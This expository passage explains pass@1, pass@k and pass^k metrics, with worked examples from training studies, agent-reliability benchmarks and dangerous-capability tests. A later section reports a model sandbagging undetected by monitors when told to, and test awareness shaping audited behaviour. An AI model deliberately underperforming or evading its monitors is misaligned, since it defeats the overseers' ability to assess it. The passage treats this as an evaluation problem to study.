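The unweighted average of a(x) is |G|², which can't be negative, so the two goals conflict only if some problems have a negative a(x) and enough weight to outweigh the rest. Equivalently, the covariance of w and a must be less than −|G|² times the average weight. Barakat and colleagues also prove that if the problems with a clearly negative a(x) are all harder than the others by some margin, there is a value of k beyond which the two goals must conflict. They acknowledge that real problems may not divide so neatly.

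Their smallest example has two problems and a model that chooses between two answers. The model solves the easy problem with probability 0.86 and the hard one with probability 0.10. The problems look almost identical to the model but have opposite answers, so raising its chance of success on one lowers its chance on the other. Here a(x) is about 0.0021 for the easy problem and −0.0013 for the hard one. Their average is positive, but at k = 10 the weights are about 0.0000002 and 3.9, so the direction of the update depends almost entirely on the hard problem. One large step to increase pass@10 raises the hard problem's success probability to about 0.21 and lowers the easy one's to about 0.72. Pass@10 rises from 0.83 to 0.95, while pass@1 falls from 0.48 to 0.46.

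Barakat and colleagues looked for the same conflict in language models by measuring gradients on MATH problems for two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama version, they used 464 problems that it solved more than 85% of the time and 86 that it solved less than 10%. The average of a(x) was positive without the weights and negative with them, even though easy problems outnumbered hard ones by more than five to one. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen version gave the same result. These tests were more likely to find a conflict because they left out problems of medium difficulty and covered only the gradients of each model's final hidden layer.

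A full training run is better evidence. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 in five runs, each on 2,000 MATH problems, and tested it on 500 others. The last column gives the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is negative when they conflict.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | +0.03 |
| 125 | 69.8% | 84.5% | −0.07 |
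| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | −0.15 |
| 375 | 68.5% | 85.0% | −0.13 |
| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | −0.25 |

Pass@1 fell by 2.4 points and pass@8 rose by about 1.7, both well outside the margin of error. The gradients conflicted early in training, as the theory predicts. The comparison is with the starting checkpoint rather than a model trained for pass@1, so it does not show how much ordinary training would have gained. It also covers only one small model and one value of k.

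This loss is more serious than the one Walder and Karkhanis found. Their models trained for pass@8 had a lower pass@1 than models trained for pass@1, but the pass@1 of Barakat and colleagues' model fell below its level before training. Yet the same kind of objective nearly quadrupled the pass@1 of Chen, Qin and colleagues' smaller model. The starting points may explain the difference. The smaller model began at 4.7%, so it had few easy problems to lose, and progress on hard ones raised both pass@1 and pass@k. Barakat and colleagues' model already solved most problems, and an objective that gives almost no weight to a problem the model solves in 90% of attempts does little to keep that rate from falling.

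Barakat and colleagues suggest capping the weights, or reducing them for problems that conflict with the average, but have tested neither. Switching to pass@1 late in training has better support because it worked in experiments by Walder and Karkhanis and by Chen, Qin and colleagues. MaxRL may reduce the problem by keeping some weight on easy problems, but its weights also favour hard ones, so the same conflict could still occur.

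## Which score answers which question

Whether to train for pass@1 or pass@k depends on how people will use the answers. Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually reads one reply, and pass@1 is the chance that this reply is correct. For this reason, Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, call it a central measure of practical performance. Pass@k suits a system that can draw many answers and reliably recognise a correct one, such as a theorem prover with a proof checker. If a system draws many answers and picks one by voting or with a reward model, the accuracy of the answer it picks must be measured separately.

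### Tasks that must succeed every time

A customer-service agent that mishandles one refund in ten can't retry those conversations until they succeed. For such work, *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k, the probability that all k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. For a single task with success probability p, pass^k equals p^k. At p = 0.9, pass^8 is only 0.43, and an agent needs a p of about 0.987 to reach a pass^8 of 0.9.

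If c of n attempts succeed, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeds. Raising c/n to the power k is simpler but overestimates pass^k on average. With 8 successes in 10 attempts and k = 5, it gives 0.33 instead of 0.22.

Two models with the same pass@1 can suit opposite purposes. In the Cover@τ example, one model solves each problem in half of its attempts, which gives it a pass@8 of 99.6% and a pass^8 of 0.4%. The other always solves the same half of the problems and scores 50% on both.

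The formula p^k holds only if attempts are independent. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that correlations between runs often cause deviations from it. For example, if outages cause failures to cluster, k successes in a row are more common than p^k predicts.

The choice of score can decide whether tuning appears worthwhile. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27b before and after reinforcement learning on Thinkingbox, a set of 507 business tasks from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026). Each version attempted every task 20 times. Pass@1 rose from about 52% to 61%, averaged over five areas of business. At k = 5 the two versions no longer differed significantly, and at k = 20 they were almost equal. A company whose agent gets one attempt should therefore prefer the tuned version, while a company that can check each result and make up to 20 attempts has little reason to prefer either.

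### A worked case from accounting

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 bookkeeping tasks, with eight runs per model on each task. The tasks are set in fictional companies with their own files and accounts, and include reconciling ledgers and posting invoices. A run passes only if it meets every criterion on an expert's list, which has 13.7 on average. The paper presents pass@8 as a ceiling on capability and pass^8 as a floor for consistency. The table shows the five models with the highest average share of criteria met.

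| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.5% | 20.1% | 1.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 7.7% | 21.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.4% | 17.9% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.1% | 13.7% | 0.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 4.0% | 14.5% | 0.0% |

A different model leads each column, but the leads are tiny. Muse Spark leads in pass@8 by about two tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol leads in pass^8 by about one.

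The gap between pass@8 and pass^8 is more informative. If Claude Fable 5 had a 9.5% chance of passing each run, regardless of the task, its pass@8 would be 55% and its pass^8 practically zero. Instead, its successes were concentrated in a fifth of the tasks, where it passed nearly half of its runs.

Pass@1 is the relevant score for a firm that wants to post an agent's work directly to its books, and pass^8 is also relevant if the same job recurs every month. Pass@8 matters only if an accountant reads up to eight drafts and recognises the correct one, which may take longer than doing the work. The tasks are unusually hard because Benchek and colleagues kept the companies on which three leading models had scored lowest.

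The ceiling applies to one model with eight attempts. Together, the nine models solved 67 of the 160 tasks (42%) at least once, about twice the best single model's share. The same number of attempts can also cost very different amounts. In a separate test with a limit of $50 per task, Claude Fable 5 cost $32.36 per run on average and Muse Spark cost $5.25, so one Claude Fable 5 run cost about as much as six Muse Spark runs.

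Grading errors widen the gap between pass@8 and pass^8. The grader, a language model, accepted 97.4% of the criteria that human experts judged to be met and 3.2% of those they judged unmet. If its errors were independent, a perfect answer to a task with 14 criteria would pass about 70% of the time, and an agent that always gave perfect answers would have a pass^8 of only about 5%. If the grader instead repeated the same mistakes on every run, that agent's pass^8 would be about 70%. With independent errors, an answer that misses one criterion would have about a 2% chance of passing, and eight such answers would have a 17% chance of producing at least one false pass.

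### Repeated attempts in tests for dangerous capabilities

An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. A 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 63% chance of at least one success over 100 independent attempts, so a low pass@1 is weak evidence of safety.

That calculation assumes each attempt has a 1% chance of success against every target. If a model always breaks into one target in a hundred and never into the others, the chance that any of 100 attempts on a randomly chosen target succeeds is still only 1%.

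Developers count attempts in different ways, sometimes within one document. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes three:

- ExploitBench asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Its score combines five attempts at each flaw, with full credit if any attempt gains the ability to run arbitrary code. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%.
- SRE-Bench asks a model to work out how 262 programs function without their source code. OpenAI measured both pass@1 and pass@4, and GPT-6 Astra had a pass@4 of 99.2%, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
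- Irregular, an outside security company, tested ten long attack scenarios. GPT-6 Astra solved nine of them at least once, with an average success rate of 59%.

Irregular's nine out of ten is closer to what a persistent attacker could achieve, while the 59% indicates how many attempts it would take. Extra attempts also give a model more chances to remember an answer. OpenAI suspects that remembered answers inflated the ExploitBench result, because in one task GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the flaw and then succeeded by recalling a different, published flaw.

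Section 3 of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a pass@1 of 100% on 35 hacking challenges from Cybench, so further attempts could not raise the score. According to Digital Applied (2026), the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports the average of five attempts on FrontierCode, a coding benchmark. That average estimates pass@1, whereas the five attempts on ExploitBench produce a best-of-five score, so readers need to know how the attempts were combined as well as how many there were.

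Anyone interpreting a score also needs to know which version of the model was tested. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). For the preceding 5.1 versions, Anthropic highlights Mythos in its comparison with Claude Opus 5 on cyber tests. In its tests for the most dangerous biological capabilities, OpenAI used "helpful-only" versions of GPT-6 Astra, which are meant not to refuse.

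The UK's AI Security Institute disabled cyber safeguards for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which used a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an infrastructure fault stopped its last run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

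Twelve successes out of 12 imply a success rate of at least 78%, at 95% confidence. Twelve failures would establish much less, because a model with a 5% success rate fails 12 times in a row more than half the time, yet has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that the 12 successes came under favourable conditions, since a setup error gave the model a head start and no security team was watching.

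Real attackers benefit from repeated attempts only if they can recognise a success and survive the failures. A hacker knows when a break-in has worked, though failed attempts may alert defenders. In biology, a novice may not be able to tell good laboratory advice from bad without trying it. OpenAI assumes that such a novice would need tailored help with many steps. If every step has to go right, the overall chance of success falls as the number of steps grows, much as pass^k falls as k grows.

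When a score measures a model's defences, repeated attempts work against the developer. In one OpenAI test of harmful requests, the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attacks. This score is pass^n for the defender, or 1 minus the attacker's pass@n. OpenAI also measured how often models resist malicious instructions hidden in outside content. The rate per attack rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. If attacks were independent, the chance of withstanding 100 of them would rise from 2% to 81%, but GPT-6 Astra's chance of withstanding 1,000 would still be only 12%.

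### What more samples cannot reveal

Drawing more samples helps only if some of them can succeed. A model that refuses a request every time has a pass@k of zero at every k, even if it is capable of answering correctly.

In OpenAI's tests, whether GPT-6 Astra scored above or below the expert baseline of 80% depended on how refusals were treated. The model scored 63% on 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge. Counting refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct raised the score to 90%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested the model, leaves refused questions out of its scores. Leaving out all 16 withheld answers here would give a score of 86%.

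Testing a helpful-only version avoids this guesswork, but it doesn't always reveal hidden ability. In predicting how mutations affect a protein, the released model scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35. In predicting which cells certain coronaviruses could enter, they scored 0.42 and 0.45, respectively.

A poor prompt or missing tools can also limit every attempt. PlanSearch found solutions that 200 ordinary samples had missed, and in Zhai and colleagues' experiments an agent limited to one search could not carry out a plan that needed two. A small token budget has the same effect. Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of the accounting criteria with $1 of tokens per task and 55.2% with $50, so sampling many $1 attempts may never reveal what the model can do in one longer attempt.

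Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) is harder to rule out. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform, it could do so without its monitors noticing. Repeated sampling can expose a model that sandbags inconsistently, but not one that sandbags in every attempt. If a model tried properly in 1% of attempts and always succeeded when it did, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of revealing the ability.

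A model that recognises a test could have a reason to underperform throughout it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts. Those audits examined behaviour rather than ability, and cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how the awareness changed what the model did. The figure is therefore a reason to look for sandbagging, but it is not evidence that the model sandbagged.

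### Sampling, prompting and fine-tuning

Better prompts and further training can raise a model's chance of success on each attempt, while drawing more samples does not. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used further training to estimate the worst-case risks of gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI planned to release. They used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as possible at threat-related biology, with access to a web browser, and at hacking challenges. It still performed worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the company's "High" risk level in both areas. Fine-tuning is an especially relevant test for gpt-oss because anyone with the weights can do it.

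The clearest comparisons come from harmless tasks. Yang and colleagues' tuned models correctly answered some factual questions that the starting checkpoint got wrong in all 128 samples, so repeated sampling can miss what fine-tuning brings out. Prompting can be enough on easier tasks. In Du and colleagues' comparison, worked examples were nearly enough on GSM8K but not on MATH-500.

Milletarì and Kundu conclude that pass@k describes the current model and neither predicts nor limits what training could achieve. Training may also add ability instead of revealing it, but that distinction matters little for a risk assessment if an attacker could do the same training. OpenAI describes its own capability results as a lower bound because better prompts, fine-tuning, longer runs or different tools might bring out more.

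### Reporting the scores

A single value of k can hide a crossover, so evaluators should plot pass@k from k = 1 to the largest k tested, and add pass^k if consistency matters. They should sample each model at its best temperature for each k, as in Bai and colleagues' search, and choose those temperatures on separate problems so that chance doesn't inflate the scores. They should also choose prompts and answer formats as carefully for the starting checkpoint as for the tuned model, or the comparison may measure formatting.

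Intervals should reflect the number of problems, because repeated attempts at one problem are not new problems. With M problems and N attempts at each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of average accuracy as

(τ² + s²/N)/M,

where τ² is the variance of the success probability across problems and s² is the average of p(1 − p). More attempts reduce only the second term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the correct standard error was 7.3 points. Treating the 400 attempts as independent tasks gave 2.5 points, which would make many chance differences look real. Small tests can also rank models wrongly. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, mentions a ranking that changed when an evaluation grew from 36 samples to 500.

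Comparisons between two checkpoints should use the difference in score on each problem. On Thinkingbox's booking tasks, the scores had standard errors of 3.3 points before tuning and 3.5 after, but the 9.3-point gain had a standard error of only 1.1. Tasks that were hard for one version tended to be hard for the other, so much of the variation cancelled out in the differences. Treating the two scores as unrelated would have given a standard error of 4.8 points and left the gain just short of significance.

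Even intervals computed over problems can mislead when a score is zero. In *APEX-Accounting*, five models had a pass^8 of 0%. Their intervals ran from 0% to 0% because resampling tasks that contain no successes always gives zero. With about 160 tasks, the true figure could be as high as 1.9%.

Reports should also give the verifier's false-acceptance and false-rejection rates, measured on whole answers if a pass depends on many separate checks. False acceptances matter most for pass@k, where they add to the credit from lucky guesses, and false rejections matter most for pass^k. Reports should also state whether technical failures count as failed attempts. *One Success Isn't Reliability* counts system errors as failed attempts, while Benchek and colleagues exclude failures outside the model's control. If 1% of runs crashed at random, counting them as failures would limit even a perfect agent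 to a pass^20 of 82%.
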